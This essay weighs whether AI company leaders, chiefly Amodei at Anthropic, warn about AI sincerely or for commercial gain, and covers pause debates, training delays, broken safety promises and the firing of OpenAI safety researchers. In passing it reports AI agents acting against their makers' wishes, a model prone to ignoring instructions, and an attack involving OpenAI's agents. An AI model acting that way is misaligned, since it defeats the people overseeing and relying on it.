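The most familiar route is motivated reasoning, in which people accept weaker evidence for conclusions they like. In the 1990s the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein and two colleagues had pairs of volunteers read the same documents from a lawsuit over a road accident. One volunteer in each pair took the plaintiff's side and the other the defendant's, and each privately predicted what the real judge had awarded. Plaintiffs predicted much larger awards than defendants, even though both could earn a bonus for accuracy. When volunteers learned which side they were on only after reading the documents, the pairs reached a settlement far more often.

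That last result supports Alexander's interest in dates, since a belief someone formed before having a stake is less likely to be a product of that stake. Altman and Musk formed their views about the danger of AI before they had a lab, but they formed their views about who should build it while planning one, so this reasoning doesn't apply to those later views.

On its own, the belief that AI might kill everyone is a reason to stop building it. It suits a founder to believe also that nobody can prevent AI from being built, and that his own company will handle it better than the others would. He could be right about the danger and still be deceiving himself about the rest. Karpf thinks every one of the leaders has convinced himself that the fate of humanity depends on his company getting there first.

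If Amodei's reasoning is motivated, that more likely shows in his optimism than in his fear. In the second pacing essay, he wrote that the right choices could make the risks of AI "very small". The forecaster Eli Lifland, of Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, disagrees in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He thinks that making the risks very small would require many years of slower development, and so probably an agreement with China, since the American lead is much shorter than that.

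Selection can produce the same pattern without anyone deceiving themselves. People who think superintelligence is impossible don't start companies to build it, and people who are certain it would kill everyone have strong reason not to. That leaves founders who think it is possible, and dangerous but manageable. Resignations then filter the staff in the same way. Mowshowitz reports that Robert O'Callahan left Google this autumn because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, and he thought AI was already moving too fast. At OpenAI, around 30 people once worked on AGI safety, and about 16 remained in 2024, by Kokotajlo's count, reported in The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI*. After departures like these, the remaining staff are on average more comfortable with building AI, even if none of them has changed their mind.

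The filter is imperfect. Paul Christiano, whom Alexander lists among the people who left, now sits on OpenAI's board, and he has said something few companies would choose to have a director say. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him, speaking for himself, as seeing a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster kills very large numbers of people or somebody overthrows the government.

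Firms can also tell the truth selectively, by publicizing only the sincere beliefs that help their business. Kokotajlo complained in 2024 that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what its researchers could publish about the risks of AGI. In that case, commercial pressure seems to have discouraged the company from discussing those risks.

Anthropic openly wants caution to benefit the company. Amodei's "race to the top" is a plan to make responsible practices attract staff, customers and good press, so that competitors copy them. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice once a few recruits have done this. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects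 that some candidates name whichever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about.

Anthropic comes close to making mixed motives its official strategy. If the plan works, the company will profit from being careful, so the profit is no sign of bad faith, but the company also can't call its carefulness a sacrifice.

### Critics who accept that the fear is real

Karpf thinks that the people giving the warnings believe them and that nobody else should. He also objects to what they want done. He says they built their identities around being more rational than everyone else, so they naturally want the industry to regulate itself, or at most want governments to enforce whatever its leaders have agreed. He expects those leaders to abandon any promise as soon as it becomes inconvenient.

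Karpf published this on 10 September, two days before Amodei's first pacing essay. By the end of November Amodei was asking for a federal law that would let regulators block a model, so Karpf was too quick to say that these people don't want government to intervene. In the meantime, though, Anthropic had been showing Congress a weaker bill, which is closer to what Karpf expected. His prediction about broken promises is easier to test and has some support.

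Karpf considers the Trump administration incompetent and authoritarian, so he doesn't want it to regulate AI. He would rather slow the industry through local fights over data centres and wait for a financial crash to weaken it. He is willing to use the insiders' warnings as another argument against data centres, but he doesn't consider the insiders reliable allies.

Talking Points Memo's *Trying to Make Sense of the AI Experts* comes close to saying that the leaders' motives are mixed. A slowdown would partly freeze the leading companies' advantage and let them earn money from ordinary models while they put off expensive research that might not pay off before their IPOs. The writer also distrusts the rationalists, but he thinks it would be wrong to dismiss the danger, because AI agents frequently do things their makers neither predicted nor wanted. He tries to ignore talk of what the programs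 "wanted" and look at what they did.

### "Why are you building it?"

People who share the fear often object more bluntly that nobody who thinks a technology might kill everyone should be building it. Alexander took this up in a later essay, *Against SURA*. The acronym stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", the view that worried companies should stop and worried employees should quit, whatever their competitors do. The replies to him below all respond to that essay, not the one on corporate plots.

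Alexander would most like a pause that binds everyone, which he calls Plan A. He doubts it will happen, so he wants to protect a fallback, Plan C. Under Plan C, the companies that take alignment seriously build up as long a lead as they can. When AI is about to become truly dangerous, they pause among themselves, use the lead to make it safe, and release it just before less careful companies catch up. Plan C won't be possible if the worried employees have all resigned by then.

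Anthropic's answer is similar. In September Amodei wrote that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". In November he added that the danger depends on who builds AI and how.

In a comment under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Roger Dearnaley supposes that things would go well about 80% of the time if you built the AI and only 60% if someone else did. Now suppose that a careful company has an even chance of getting there first. The chance of a good outcome is then 70% if it stays in the race and 60% if it quits, so on these figures it should stay. But this assumes that everyone else would go just as fast without it. If its departure slowed the race enough to raise the 60% to 75%, it should quit.

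Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic therefore draws its competitors into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence, and he considers even Anthropic's practices woefully inadequate. History supports him. In 2023 a commenter on Akash's *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post* pointed out that the front-runners in the race that safety advocates had feared were all AI safety companies, and that ChatGPT had drawn billions of dollars into making AI more capable.

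Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has counted Alexander among his heroes since he was a teenager. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he judges Plan C by a standard from Alexander's older writing, which recommended "asymmetric weapons", methods such as honest debate that work better for people who are right than for people who are wrong. Buterin argues that Plan C fails this standard because anybody can decide that he is the good guy and must therefore get there first. He says the plan amounts to basically the same thing as the cruder nationalism of some American technologists.

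OpenAI was founded in response to Google, and Anthropic in response to OpenAI, which supports Buterin's argument here. The founders thought each decision was justified, and the result was more companies in the race.

Alexander answered Buterin on X, and *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes part of the answer. Alexander repeats that he wants a mutual pause or, failing that, a pause among the most careful companies. But he says that failing to reach a bargain doesn't mean the better side should surrender. He thinks war is evil but would not ask Ukrainians to desert their army. He wishes nobody had nuclear weapons but would not want one country to give them up while its enemies kept theirs.

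Pace offers different comparisons. In one, drug cartels are arming themselves to overthrow the Mexican government. A group of citizens arms itself to overthrow the government first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy afterwards. If the government stopped the cartels, it would be unlikely to reward the citizens.

Alexander's comparisons fit if a careful company mostly replaces a careless one, while Pace's fit if each new company adds its own danger. Anthropic probably does some of both, and nobody has measured how much of each. Alexander is fairly optimistic about the fallback. He puts the overall chance of doom at 25% but thinks a really good version of Plan C would work more than 90% of the time. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, told Alexander it was "extremely wild" to expect one side to solve alignment with a lead of 6 to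 12 months.

Geoffrey Irving, a former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researcher, thinks Alexander chose too easy a target. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), he proposes that one company publicly stop its frontier training and start again if the others don't follow. It would move its researchers to alignment and products instead of dismissing them. This is a good reply to the companies' main argument, that stopping would leave the field to less careful rivals. That is a reason not to stop permanently, but a company that paused for a few months would lose part of its lead and could then return. Irving concedes that the company would have to judge from ambiguous signs whether its rivals were following, and companies don't usually act on such evidence.

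Amodei's answer is also incomplete. Mowshowitz wants him to respond to Alexander's request and say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if it covered everyone. A founder who builds AI only because his rivals will should say yes. But Amodei has called a pause undesirable as well as infeasible, citing not only authoritarian states but also the benefits of AI and his belief that it can be built safely. Those last two reasons would remain even if every rival stopped. So "someone worse would do it" only partly explains what Anthropic is doing, though Amodei hasn't hidden his other reasons.

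### What Anthropic has given up

A company's sacrifices are better evidence of its leaders' motives than what the leaders say. A leader with disinterested fear should accept such sacrifices more readily than one with mixed motives. If he were three times as likely to accept a particular sacrifice, learning of it would turn the odds in the example above from 2.4 to 1 in favour of mixed motives to 5 to 4 in favour of disinterested fear. An action that required no sacrifice would leave the odds unchanged.

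Amodei's essay of 30 November gave several possible examples. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January so that it could improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. It had moved dozens of engineers from making models more capable to safety, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic was also holding back some newer models from general release until it had better filters against misuse, and it had begun its trial of waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to develop more capable ones.

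Forecasters doubt that the training delay will gain much time. Lifland's group estimated the effect of each measure with its own model of AI progress. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), Gould and Bostock used the same group's model to estimate when superintelligence would arrive, so the two sets of estimates are not independent.

| Measure | Median delay, according to Lifland | Delay to superintelligence, according to Gould and Bostock |
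| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining six weeks late | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities | No estimate |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks for fully automated AI research, about 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work | 37 days |
| Wait of 60 days (Gould and Bostock) or 60–90 days (Lifland) | About 2 months for AI research, 3.5–5 months for white-collar work | 126 days |

The delays are short because researchers keep working with their best existing model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland thinks his estimate of the training delay is a little too low. Even so, the estimate is a tiny fraction of the year or two that Amodei said in September would greatly reduce the risk.

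The test of sincerity, though, is how much Anthropic lost, and a measure could hurt a company badly while giving the world only a few days of extra time. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. If he's right, Anthropic risked a good part of its lead.

*Same Song, New Ticker*, from the software developer's newsletter Tech Trenches, argues that Anthropic risked very little. It points out that no outsider saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. The products that bring in money arrived on time, with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 released on 9 November, ten days before Anthropic's shares began trading. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway.

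The newsletter's best discovery helps Anthropic as well as its critics. Anthropic had already disclosed in its IPO filing on 26 October that it had recently delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month, so Amodei was presenting old news as a fresh example of leadership. But the earlier disclosure also means he can't have invented the delay for his essay. Because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk, even the newsletter's sceptical author believes there was some delay.

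Anthropic's treatment of Mythos earlier in the year looks like a larger sacrifice. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held the model back from February to June and had probably given up a significant part of its several-month lead. That is his own estimate, and the warnings about Mythos were also good publicity. Still, a company would not normally give up four months of general sales of its best model for publicity.

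OpenAI offers a weaker example. It cancelled the release of its Astra 6.1 model this autumn because it found the model unreliable and prone to ignoring instructions, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. A company with no interest in safety might have done the same, because customers don't want a model like that.

### Promises that did not last

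The record on earlier commitments is worse. OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to its Superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI much smarter than people. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024, saying the team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that OpenAI closed the team that week and said it was integrating the members into its other research.

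Anthropic has done better at keeping its September 2026 promise to give outside evaluators "employee-like access", but has not fully kept it. Mother Jones reports that six METR staff are to have such access, at the company's discretion. Mowshowitz praises the companies for letting evaluators in, but says they are not giving the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

Karpf could fairly cite both cases. They suggest that companies often compromise on safety when it conflicts with their needs, as one would expect from mixed motives. They are poor evidence of a pretext, because an executive who sincerely fears AI may also break a promise when short of computing power or worried about leaks to a competitor.

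### The three dismissals at OpenAI

At the start of October OpenAI fired Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, three safety researchers who had been posting about the dangers of AI. On 10 September Balesni had written that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. The next day Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy to be allowed to say so.

OpenAI first said that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees, saying that the firings had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had fired them for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interest of OpenAI as a corporation", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. He had been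 working with other companies on preserving people's ability to monitor what advanced models are doing, and the letter says that he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Korbak said the company had told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, which it had brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. He wrote that talking to METR was his job, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

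OpenAI replied the next day. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* prints the statement in full. OpenAI said its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described, but it did not say what the breach was. It also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that it forgave good-faith mistakes. It agreed with the researchers that the whole industry should commit to keeping its models monitorable.

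Without that detail, nobody outside OpenAI can tell which account is right. The company had let the three post alarming things for weeks before it acted, which fits its claim that the posts were not the reason. But Korbak says the company objected to how he communicated with METR, and OpenAI says that working with independent safety organisations is a core part of its safety work. A company sincerely worried about extinction can still punish leaks, or use a rule about leaks to get rid of awkward employees.

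Whatever the reason, the firings make other evidence harder to trust. When a reader of StanislavKrym's post asked how anyone would know if Anthropic's delay was a sham, another replied that someone would blow the whistle. That answer is reasonable as long as employees in the industry don't expect to be fired for talking to outsiders.

### When a motive matters

A company's warning can be true even if the company profits from it. People can ignore a speaker's motive if he gives evidence they can examine. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack and published a detailed report in August, so nobody has to take Amodei's word for what OpenAI's agents did.

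Motive matters when a speaker asks to be believed, because his statement is evidence only to the extent that he would be less likely to make it if it were false. A statement that hurts the speaker is therefore stronger evidence, so Hubinger's admission that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence deserves more weight than a general warning from its chief executive.

Many of the claims that matter most fall between these cases. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and reported on 5 November that its AI was improving roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI was helping with the work. Their report is much better evidence than the company's own word. But Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, which its co-founder Sam McCandlish said was proprietary and could have helped competitors. One sceptic wrote that the report was "missing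 too much", and Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and is herself very worried, agreed that the debate urgently needs more concrete evidence. McCandlish's explanation is believable but also convenient, and readers can't check it without seeing what was redacted.

By the same standard, the companies' reassurances deserve more suspicion than their warnings. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the belief that it can build superintelligence safely, and much of the case for that belief rests on its own judgement. Amodei says the company would stop if it came to believe it couldn't do so safely. Mowshowitz found no explanation in the essay of why Amodei thinks Anthropic would realise this in time.
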